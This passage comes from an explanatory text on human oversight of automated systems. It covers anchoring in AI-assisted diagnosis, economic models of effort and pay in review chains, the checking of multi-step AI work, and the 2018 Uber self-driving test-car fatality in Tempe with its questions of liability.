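A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer statements and ratings from 0 to 100. When the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had already seen its verdict rated the defendants at 28, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. After both groups had seen the AI's verdicts, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three misleading cases right.

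### Keeping the judgments apart

In all three experiments, the person who judged first also decided what to do about a disagreement with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative in which the person and the AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

The tie-break method beat AI advice in all ten existing datasets on which it was tested. The datasets contain more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45, and came from the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, about a third of the total.

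| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Right after AI advice | Right after a tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answer. This served them well when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. In every 100 cases, advice leads to about 17.5 correct answers among the disagreements, and a tie-break leads to about 21. (The pooled estimate is a little higher because it comes from a statistical model fitted to all the datasets.)

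The tie-break method is worse than advice when the AI is wrong. Across all cases, it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those figures held for other AIs, the method would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. It would therefore not have saved the heart-sound physicians from a completely broken AI. If people's accuracy is h, the AI's is a, and everyone's errors are independent, the method is right with probability

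ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The method gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. If each person is right 75% of the time (h), the method is right 90% of the time when the AI's accuracy is 90%, but only 56% of the time when the AI is always wrong.

But keeping the answers separate also gives the hospital a record of how often its doctors and its AI disagree before either has influenced the other. In the example above, that rate would rise from 30% to 75% as the AI failed. Most of the physicians didn't notice such a change, but a computer counting disagreements could easily detect it.

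The comparison isn't quite fair to AI advice, because the tie-break method uses more labour. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The first person might also try less hard in practice. Berger and colleagues combined answers from people who had worked without AI or a tie-breaker. A doctor who knows that an AI and perhaps a colleague will also judge the scan has a reason to free-ride, as in the human-first benchmark.

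### Radiologists who took longer with AI

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists took slightly longer when they had AI advice, though they should have finished sooner if the advice made them try less hard. The 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's probability for each disease and sometimes without. They spent an average of 2 minutes 47 seconds on each patient, and the AI slowed them down by about 4%, or roughly seven seconds.

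Most of them earned a fixed rate per case, so they had a reason to hurry. They also had little reason to act more diligent than usual, because the researchers didn't explicitly tell them that the software was timing them. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed these patients, which suggests that they took the task about as seriously as their normal work.

This is evidence against a simple fall in effort. But as with the recruiters, there could be some crowd-out that doesn't show in the totals, because reading the AI's probabilities may take longer than seven seconds.

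Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to them. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet their average accuracy didn't improve. They did better when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. For example, a radiologist who is rightly confident that a lung is clear might become less sure after seeing the AI give a 40% probability of disease. Overall, they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, so evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of a disease moved them as if it were about 1.4 to 1.

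In one part of the study, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed the same patients with it. This resembles judging first, but it can't isolate the effect of order, because the radiologists always saw the AI's predictions on their second look at the X-ray. In another part, 33 radiologists assessed each patient with and without the AI in sessions at least two weeks apart, to give them time to forget. The researchers found no evidence that the order of the conditions affected the quality of the diagnoses.

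### When the AI writes the first draft

AI does seem to save time when it does part of the job instead of adding an opinion. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed initial assessments of heart scans. An AI had made some of these assessments, and sonographers, the technicians who normally make them, had made the others. The cardiologists spent less time on the AI's assessments and made substantial changes to them less often.

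Because the trial was blinded, trust in the AI can't easily explain the difference. Final assessments in the AI group were also closer to the ones cardiologists had originally made for the same patients. Most likely, then, the AI's drafts needed less correction, which would make the reduced effort efficient slackening. But cardiologists in both groups saw a draft first, so the trial can't show how much seeing a draft anchors them.

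A newer trial had similar results. In *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, Buzby (2026) reports that cardiologists couldn't tell AI drafts of heart-scan reports from human ones, and that the AI's reports were no worse by the trial's standard.

An AI can save clinicians time even if they don't take its advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that correctly identified every case of severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With the AI, they reported faster, but their diagnoses changed little. It influenced the most experienced cardiologists least.

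Clinicians may become less reluctant to follow an AI as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but this fell to 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its flags properly. Diagnostic speed stayed about the same, which is some evidence that they weren't trying less hard, and patient mortality didn't change. But both measures could miss a small rise in false diagnoses. To find out, the hospital would need independent experts to review a sample of the flags that radiologists accepted in each year.

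### Where to put the reader in breast screening

Anchoring can be severe in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. (Part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping, not from wrong ones doing harm.)

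European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, so an AI can replace one of them. Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, compared two radiologists with one radiologist and an AI on the same 55,581 women. The radiologist and AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. The radiologists made their initial readings without seeing the AI's answer, so it could not anchor their judgement at that stage. Doubtful cases were then settled by discussion.

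Alternatively, the AI can go first and decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, the AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, who could see its marks on suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings than when two of them read every mammogram, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

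If the radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI, they might have missed more cancers that were then found before the next screening. In the trial's 2026 results, there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be chance. Any anchoring was evidently too weak to cancel out the AI's benefits, but the trial didn't test whether radiologists would have done even better by judging before they saw the AI's marks.

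A programme could save far more work by having radiologists read only the mammograms the AI flags. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI flags 1,000 mammograms, including 54 of the 60. One radiologist would then do 1,000 readings instead of the 20,000 needed for two radiologists to read every mammogram. But as with selective automation of fact-checking, nobody would catch the six cancers the AI missed.

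## Two models of where the human should stand in a chain

A mammogram may pass through an AI, one or two radiologists and a discussion before anyone decides whether to call the woman back. In a process like this, an employer has to decide where to put the machine, and that choice affects how hard the people at the other steps work.

Two economic models of this problem describe different risks. In one, workers can see whether the person before them did the job, and a machine in the wrong place stops them from seeing this. In the other, reviewers correct an early worker's mistakes so well that the employer can no longer tell whether the early worker was careful.

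### Shirking that spreads down the line

In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Xienan Cheng, Mustafa Dogan and Pinar Yildirim study a team whose members work on a project one after another. Each worker either does the job properly, at an effort cost of c, or shirks. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each worker a wage only if it does. But each worker can see whether the previous one shirked. This part of the model comes from Eyal Winter's *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010).

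The workers' efforts are *complements*, meaning that each person's effort achieves more when the others work too. A film editor, for example, can do little with footage that the camera operator shot out of focus. A worker who sees that the previous one shirked therefore has little reason to work and shirks too, and so does each worker further down the line. The workers know this in advance, which makes shirking much less attractive.

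Let p_k be the chance that the project succeeds when k of the n workers exert effort. (This p is a chance of success, not the machine's error rate.) If worker i works, everyone after them works too, so i expects p_n × w_i − c. If worker i shirks, only the i − 1 people before them have worked, so i expects p_(i−1) × w_i. The lowest wage that keeps worker i working makes the two equal:

w_i = c / (p_n − p_(i−1)).

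In one example, a team of three has c = 1, and its project succeeds 10% of the time if nobody works, 20% if one person does, 40% if two do and 80% if all three do.

| Worker | Chance of success if this worker shirks | Wage if the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 1.43 |
| Middle | 20% | 1.67 |
| Last | 40% | 2.50 |

The wages add up to 5.60. If the workers couldn't see each other, each would need 2.50, or 7.50 in total. Letting them see each other therefore cuts the wage bill by about a quarter, even though the employer learns nothing about who worked.

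*Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006), an earlier version of the same work, shows that workers don't need to see everyone before them. A simple chain, in which each worker sees only the one before, is as good as any other arrangement because news of shirking still reaches the end of the line. Winter also cites a study in which software teams that shared a "war room" were twice as productive as similar teams in ordinary offices. That fits the theory, but the shared room may also have helped by letting people answer each other's questions.

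All three workers do equally hard work, but the last earns the most because no later worker can react if they shirk. *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams* (Gershkov and Winter, 2014) concludes that an employer should monitor workers near the end of the line more closely. Suppose a supervisor's reports on whether someone worked are right 80% of the time, and the employer pays only if the project succeeds and the report is good. In the example, this monitoring cuts the first worker's expected pay from 1.14 to 1.03 and the last worker's from 2.00 to 1.14.

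### Where the machine does least damage

The employer can now replace one worker with a machine that always works and costs 1 to run, the same as a worker's effort. For simplicity, suppose everyone knows which post the machine is in.

| Machine's post | Human wages if the project succeeds | Employer's expected cost, including the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 4.48 |
| First | 4.17 | 4.33 |
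| Middle | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Last | 4.17 | 4.33 |

If the machine goes first or last, the two people stand next to each other, and one can react if the other shirks. They need wages of 1.67 and 2.50. If the machine goes in the middle, the last worker sees only the machine, which always works, and so can't react when the first worker shirks. The first worker then needs 2.50 instead of 1.43, and the employer would be better off without the machine.

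However, everybody works in all four cases, so the project succeeds just as often. A badly placed machine doesn't reduce effort in this model, because the employer pays whatever it takes to keep everybody working. The extra 0.52 that the employer spends when the machine is in the middle goes to the workers, and nobody wastes any effort.

In the full model, workers know how likely the machine is to hold each position in the chain, but not which position it holds on a particular project. Cheng and colleagues prove that the employer should then choose the machine's position at random. In a team of three, the machine should never replace the middle worker, and should replace the last worker at least as often as the first.

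Under their formulas, the employer in the example should put the machine last on 55% of projects and first on the other 45%. This lowers the expected cost from 4.33 to 4.27 because the middle worker doesn't know whether a person comes next. That worker would need to be paid 1.67 if the machine were always first and 2.50 if it were always last, which averages 2.13 at these odds, but will work for 2.04 when the order is uncertain.

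Random replacement raises some workers' wages but not everyone's earnings. The last worker still gets 2.50 for each successful project but now works on fewer than half of the projects. That worker's expected gain per project, after the cost of effort, falls from 1.00 to 0.45, while the middle worker's rises from 0.33 to 0.63.

The employer can even do better by switching the machine off for some projects. This is true when p_1² is larger than p_0 × p_3, which means that one person's effort multiplies the chance of success by more than the other two people's efforts do together. The example doesn't meet this condition, but it would if a project on which nobody worked succeeded 1% of the time instead of 10%. The employer should then put the machine last on about 56% of projects and switch it off for the rest.

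A machine that is always in the line guarantees that at least one step gets done. The first worker therefore loses less if effort collapses across the line, and so needs higher pay. But leaving the machine idle saves only about 0.4% in this example, so a firm would lose little by making the wrong choice.

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the remaining people should still stand next to each other when there is more than one machine. Having the machine do part of someone's task doesn't help, because it hides that person's shirking as much as it lightens their work.

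The employer would do better with the AI mentioned earlier that occasionally does not do its work, if it stops whenever the previous worker has shirked. The employer should always put this machine last, which would bring the cost in the example down to 3.48. In equilibrium the machine never stops, because the threat keeps everyone working. But it's hard to see why an employer would use it this way, since a machine that can recognise shirking could report it, and the employer could then pay people for their effort directly.

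### Why checking is different

We can't use this model to decide where to put an overseer, because its machine never makes a mistake. The workers monitor one another, not the machine. If the machine sometimes failed, the next worker would see an unfinished task and stop working, so the failure would spread down the line just as a person's shirking does.

Checking also gives people a different incentive. A proofreader's effort achieves more when the writer has been careless, whereas a film editor's effort achieves more when the camera operator has been careful. The writer's and proofreader's efforts are *substitutes*, and Winter shows that in such cases the threat that shirking will spread no longer deters it.

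For example, suppose a document is right 20% of the time if neither the writer nor the proofreader is careful, 80% if one of them is, and 90% if both are. Each is careful only if it raises their expected pay by at least 1. A proofreader who follows a careful writer adds only 10 percentage points, so the employer must pay the proofreader 10 for a correct document. At that wage, carefully checking a careless writer's work raises the proofreader's expected pay from 2 to 8. The writer therefore knows that the proofreader will be careful either way. This means the writer's care also adds only 10 percentage points, so the writer needs a wage of 10 as well, whether or not the proofreader can see how careful the writer was.

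An employer in this position can't rely on workers to discipline each other. Gershkov and Winter find that the employer should monitor them more closely than it would if their efforts were complements.

### How review hides carelessness

A good proofreader also makes it harder to tell whether the writer was careful, because the final document is usually right either way. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) studies how an employer can still reward the person at the start of the chain.

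In Ye's model, an analyst files a report that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a loan is sound. A more careful analyst is more likely to be right, but nobody else can see how careful the analyst was. Reviewers then examine the report one after another, and each may change the answer.

*Preservation*, S, is the chance that a correct first report is still correct at the end of the review. *Repair*, R, is the chance that a wrong first report is correct by then.

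The employer might reward the analyst when the final answer is right, which we can call *outcome pay*. If the first report is correct with probability a, the final answer is correct with probability

aS + (1 − a)R.

If care raises a by Δ, it raises this probability by Δ(S − R). The analyst's incentive therefore depends on how much the final answer still reflects the first one.

Alternatively, the employer might reward the analyst when the final answer matches the first report, which we can call *agreement pay*. A correct report survives with probability S. A wrong one survives if the reviewers fail to repair it, which happens with probability 1 − R. The two answers therefore agree with probability

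aS + (1 − a)(1 − R),

and care raises this by Δ(S + R − 1).

Weak and strong reviewers have opposite effects on the two kinds of pay. In the table below, the analyst is right 90% of the time with care and 70% without it, and care costs the analyst $3 per report. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is $3 divided by the amount that care raises the chance of earning the bonus.

| | Weak review (S = 0.95, R = 0.20) | Strong review (S = 0.98, R = 0.90) |
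|---|---|---|
| Outcome incentive, S − R | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Agreement incentive, S + R − 1 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Final answer right: with care / without | 87.5% / 72.5% | 97.2% / 95.6% |
| Answers agree: with care / without | 93.5% / 90.5% | 89.2% / 71.6% |
| Bonus needed for a right final answer | $20 | $188 |
| Bonus needed for agreement | $100 | $17 |

Weak reviewers let most mistakes through, so a careless analyst often ends up with a wrong final answer and loses the outcome bonus. But a careless analyst hardly ever loses an agreement bonus, because weak reviewers rarely change anything.

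Strong reviewers fix nine out of ten mistakes, so the final answer is almost as likely to be right after careless work as after careful work. Paying people when the final answer is right therefore gives them almost no incentive to be careful. Paying them when the reviewer agrees with their report works well, because strong reviewers usually overturn wrong reports.

The comparison depends only on R, because a higher S helps both kinds of pay equally. Ye proves that agreement pay needs the smaller bonus whenever reviewers repair at least half of the wrong reports, as long as taking care makes both rewards more likely.

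Ye models human reviewers, but the formulas hold for any fixed review rule, so a machine can take the reviewers' place. If the machine never makes a correct report wrong, S is 1 and the outcome incentive is 1 − R. This equals the human-first benchmark when the person faces no penalty for a caught error. Agreement pay adds such a penalty, as embarrassment may have done for tennis umpires.

The contracting paradox arises when a good machine comes before the person, while here outcome pay becomes expensive because a good machine comes after.

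### Is the early effort still worth buying?

Under strong review, outcome pay stops motivating careful early work because that care has little effect on the final answer. In the example, care raises final accuracy by 15 percentage points under weak review but only 1.6 points under strong review. If each wrong final answer costs the employer $100, care is worth $15 per report with weak reviewers and $1.60 with strong ones. Care costs the analyst $3, so with strong reviewers the analyst should try less hard, which would be efficient slackening.

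Agreement pay is useful when mistakes are more serious. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, care is worth $16 even with strong reviewers. An outcome bonus would cost the employer about $182 per report on average, so it wouldn't offer one. An agreement bonus would cost about $15.20, which leaves a small profit.

The formulas also leave out reasons the employer might have for wanting careful first reports. Repairing a mistake may take a specialist's time. The machine may break down, as the line-calling system at Wimbledon did, leaving only the first report.

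If the employer keeps the first report and later finds out the truth, it doesn't need either kind of pay, because it can reward the analyst for the accuracy of that report. In the example, a $15 bonus would be enough however good the reviewers were. Tennis has the records to do this, but a bank that rejects a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. The bank can still compare the analyst's recommendation with the final one.

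### More reviewers, less credit

Adding reviewers can eliminate the outcome incentive even if they barely improve the decision. In Ye's numerical example, a careful analyst is right 65% of the time, and each reviewer sees only the latest answer and one new piece of evidence.

| Number of reviewers | Final answer right | Wrong first reports repaired (R) | Outcome incentive | Agreement incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
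| 1 | 67.6% | 31% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 70.3% | 53% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 75.7% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Ten reviewers raise accuracy by less than 9 percentage points but remove 93% of the outcome incentive. The reviewers aren't very accurate and sometimes overturn correct reports, but after all ten have acted, the final answer depends mostly on their evidence and hardly at all on the initial report.

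The result reverses if the first report is too reliable to question. In this example, no single reviewer's evidence is strong enough to overturn a report that is right at least 77% of the time. Every reviewer copies such a report, so S is 1 and R is 0. Outcome pay keeps its full strength, but agreement pay has no effect because the answers always agree.

Whether the outcome incentive disappears depends on how much of the earlier answers each reviewer can see. If reviewers can see all of them, they may settle on one answer early and stop using their own evidence. The first report then keeps some influence no matter how many reviewers there are.

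### How agreement pay can go wrong

Agreement pay can reward carelessness if the reviewers are bad enough. If they preserve 60% of correct reports and repair 30% of wrong ones, S + R − 1 is −0.1. A wrong report then survives 70% of the time and a correct one 60%, so the analyst is more likely to earn the bonus by being careless. An employer can estimate S and R by checking a sample of cases where it knows the truth. For example, if 784 of 800 correct first reports survive and reviewers repair 180 of 200 wrong ones, S is 0.98 and R is 0.90.

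It can also reward conformity when one answer is much more common than the other. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything without looking will agree with a good reviewer about 99% of the time. Ye suggests paying different amounts for different combinations of first and final answers. An unusual report that the reviewer upholds may be better evidence of care than a routine one, so the bank could pay more for upheld fraud warnings.

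A machine reviewer creates another opportunity for cheating. In Ye's model, the analyst can't choose what to report after investigating, but a real analyst with access to the reviewing machine could run it in advance and submit its answer, which would guarantee agreement without any work. Some people in the image-sorting experiment similarly copied the AI's label for a bonus.

However, machines have one advantage over people as reviewers. Ye takes reviewers' behaviour as given, but people may check less once they trust an analyst to be careful. R would then fall, and agreement pay would become weaker just when it seemed to be working. A machine's repair rate wouldn't fall for this reason.

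The formulas are based on the assumption that care affects the final answer only by making the first report more accurate. If reviewers can also see the analyst's notes or how long the investigation took, they may treat careful and careless work differently, and S and R would then not capture the full effect of care on the final answer.

### One check at the end of several automated steps

When machines do most of the work, an employer also has to decide how often a person should check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which an AI can do several steps in a row, passing each result straight to the next step. For example, an AI might find data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist might then read only the report.

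In their model, the person checks the last step's output and asks the AI to start again if it's wrong. Checking takes the same time however many steps came before it, but a longer chain is more likely to fail. If each attempt takes t minutes of the person's time, the expected total is t divided by the product of the AI's success rates at each step. With three steps, the average number of checks is as follows.

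| AI's success rate at each step | Check after every step | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.0 |

One check at the end is better whenever the AI succeeds at each step more than about 58% of the time.

When an AI can do several steps in a row, it can be worth automating a step that a person does faster by hand. Suppose the AI always succeeds at the first and third of three steps but gets the middle one right only 70% of the time. The person needs one minute to manage each attempt, whether it covers one step or all three, and 1.2 minutes to do the middle step by hand. On its own, the middle step is faster by hand, because the AI would need about 1.4 minutes on average. But doing it by hand splits the chain, so the person has to manage the first and third steps separately, and the total is 3.2 minutes. Leaving all three steps to the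 AI takes about 1.4 minutes.

The order of the steps therefore matters, as does the number the AI can do. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which the AI is perfect at half of the steps and nearly useless at the rest. With ten steps, the job takes 30 units of time if the steps that are easy for the AI alternate with the hard ones, and 26 if the easy steps are grouped together. They suggest that this makes AI more useful for preparing lectures than for tutoring, where the teacher must keep responding to the student.

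They also found some evidence for this pattern by combining data on how people use Anthropic's models with descriptions of occupations. Steps done by AI tended to come in unbroken runs, and AI was more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps. But a language model put each occupation's steps in order, and the data don't show whether anyone checked the result at the end.

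The model assumes that the person recognises every failure. In one of its examples, the employer hands a difficult step to the AI as soon as the AI's general quality passes a threshold. At that point, the AI succeeds at the difficult step only 21% of the time and completes the whole chain 16% of the time, so the person rejects about five outputs for every one they accept. This is still the cheapest option because checking takes less skill than doing the difficult step by hand. If a less skilled checker can't tell good work from bad, the saving disappears.

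The model also leaves out the checker's effort, but the human-last benchmark suggests fewer checks could help here. Suppose each of three steps goes wrong 5% of the time and the other numbers are the same as before. Someone who checks each step separately will use half effort each time and miss 7.5 errors for every 100 finished products. At the end of the chain, there is a 14% chance that at least one step has gone wrong, which is enough to justify full effort. One thorough check would catch everything. It would take 5 units of effort per product instead of 3.75, but prevent losses of 7.5.

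This works only if early mistakes are still visible at the end. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors after each step, about 3% of finished products will contain a mistake. One check at the end does equally well if it catches 80% of the errors from every step. But a reviewer reading a polished report may not be able to tell that the AI used the wrong year's data. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors from the first two steps, about 7% of finished products will contain a mistake. It may then be worth having someone look at the data before the AI begins the analysis, even though this breaks the chain.

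## The Tempe test-car crash and liability for an overseer's lapse

The safety driver in a self-driving test car is the last check on an automated system, but has only seconds to catch a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before the impact.

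The Tempe crash does not fit well with the idea that people check more carefully when they have more to lose. The driver risked losing her job and her freedom if there was a fatal crash, and she still looked away.

### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

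| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects an object and labels it a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It changes the label to "other", meaning unknown |
| 4.2 | It changes the label back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between the two |
| 2.6 | It labels the object a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It labels the object unknown, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It labels the object a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second |
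| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system sometimes braked for hazards that didn't exist. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal that the delay had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it wouldn't brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

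The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking. Uber had switched this off during automated driving, partly because the Volvo system's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

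An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the driver's view and calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to react.

### One driver and an unwatched camera

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

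The driver's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. (Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another phone.)

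A camera recorded all of this, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Its policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash. She had received a reward for good performance in late 2017.

### Was looking away a rational choice?

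In the human-last benchmark, even a terrible penalty provides little motive to check if the overseer thinks an error is unlikely enough.

We can roughly estimate the risk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, at about 24 minutes a lap, so there was one death in roughly 20,000 hours of driving. If avoiding such a crash were worth $1 million to the driver, each hour of not watching the road would cost her about $50 in expected harm to herself, which is a lot for an hour of television.

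But the true rate can't be estimated precisely from one crash, and the same calculation could reasonably give anything from about $1 to $280 an hour. It also leaves out crashes that attentive drivers prevented, so the real risk of looking away was probably higher than estimated.

The driver had even less evidence about the risk. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. If none of those trips had ended in a serious crash, that record would be almost as likely with one dangerous trip in 5,000 as with one in 50,000. Her experience could easily have made the car seem safer than it was, although her training had covered the system's limitations and jaywalking pedestrians.

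The risk of dismissal was probably small as well. Suppose losing the job would cost a driver $10,000, and a supervisor watches one shift in 500. Using a phone then costs the driver an average of $20 per shift. If the supervisor watched one shift in ten, the average would be $1,000. Uber could have strengthened the incentive a great deal by checking more often, without making the punishment harsher.

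Driving also differs from most of the work in earlier sections because a camera can at least record where a driver is looking. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The chime doesn't guarantee attention, since people can stare at a road while thinking about something else, but it would have interrupted this driver many times.

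### Or a failure of attention?

The NTSB blamed complacency for the driver's distraction, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures.

The driver's attention probably didn't just fade during this trip. She took out a phone about 15 minutes before setting off, and the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. She had been driving for less than an hour when the car crashed, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. If she was watching the show, she chose to do so before the trip could have tired her.

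That choice may still have stemmed partly from the limits of attention. Watching a car drive itself around the same 11-mile loop is tedious, and someone who has done it dozens of times may bring a distraction because they know how hard it will be to concentrate. In the benchmark's terms, tedium makes effort harder, while the car's good record makes effort seem less useful. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

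The driver was still checking the road some of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and 16 of those glances lasted less than three seconds. This resembles the strategy that Moray and Inagaki described as sensible, where an operator looks at a reliable machine only now and then. But their argument depends on how much damage a failure does before the operator's next look. A failure in a factory might take an hour to become expensive, while on this road looking away for five seconds was enough to miss the whole emergency.

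Uber's footage of its drivers might have shown how much incentives and tiring attention each matter, which one driver's behaviour can't. If drivers looked away more after the company removed the second person from the car, or less after it dismissed a colleague for using a phone, that would suggest they were responding to incentives. Looking away more as each shift went on, whatever the penalties, would suggest that their attention was running out. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

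### Who paid for the crash

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising drivers weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

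Uber did face some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation. At the end of 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can protect the good reputation of an automated system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened.

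One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose got so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When he began to lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning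 came back, as if he were making things worse.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it hadn't delivered a dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation, whereas people look for someone to blame immediately after a dramatic crash. These are a few chosen cases, so they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

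The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Elish notes that the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver had no say in how the car braked or how many people sat in it. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking up, and she had a brake pedal. She deserved some blame, but so did the people who made her attention the only remaining safeguard and then didn't check whether she was watching the road.

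Who gets blamed for a crash also affects the risk of another, because a company that expects its safety drivers to take the blame has less reason to improve the car.

### When the maker's effort is hidden

Two recent economic models cover this problem for AI that gives advice. In each, an error can harm a third party, and both the AI's maker and its user can reduce that risk.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an AI developer and an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. The developer invests in the AI's accuracy and sets a price. The expert sees the price but not the investment, and decides whether to buy. The AI then gives its advice. The expert decides whether to check it, at a cost, and then chooses a safe option or a risky one. A hallucinating AI gives random advice, which is right half the time.

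If the expert is liable for harm, they check exactly as much as they should, because they bear the full consequences of a mistake. But the developer invests nothing in improving the machine, because experts won't pay more for an improvement they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest. But the expert may check too little, because someone else will pay for a mistake. The expert may still be careful out of concern for their reputation or for patients.

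The table uses the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations. The risky option is worth 4 to the expert, but 30% of the time it causes the victim a loss of 20 and the expert a reputational loss of 4. Checking costs 0.2 and finds 80% of hallucinations. "Total benefit" is what the developer and expert gain together after paying for any harm.

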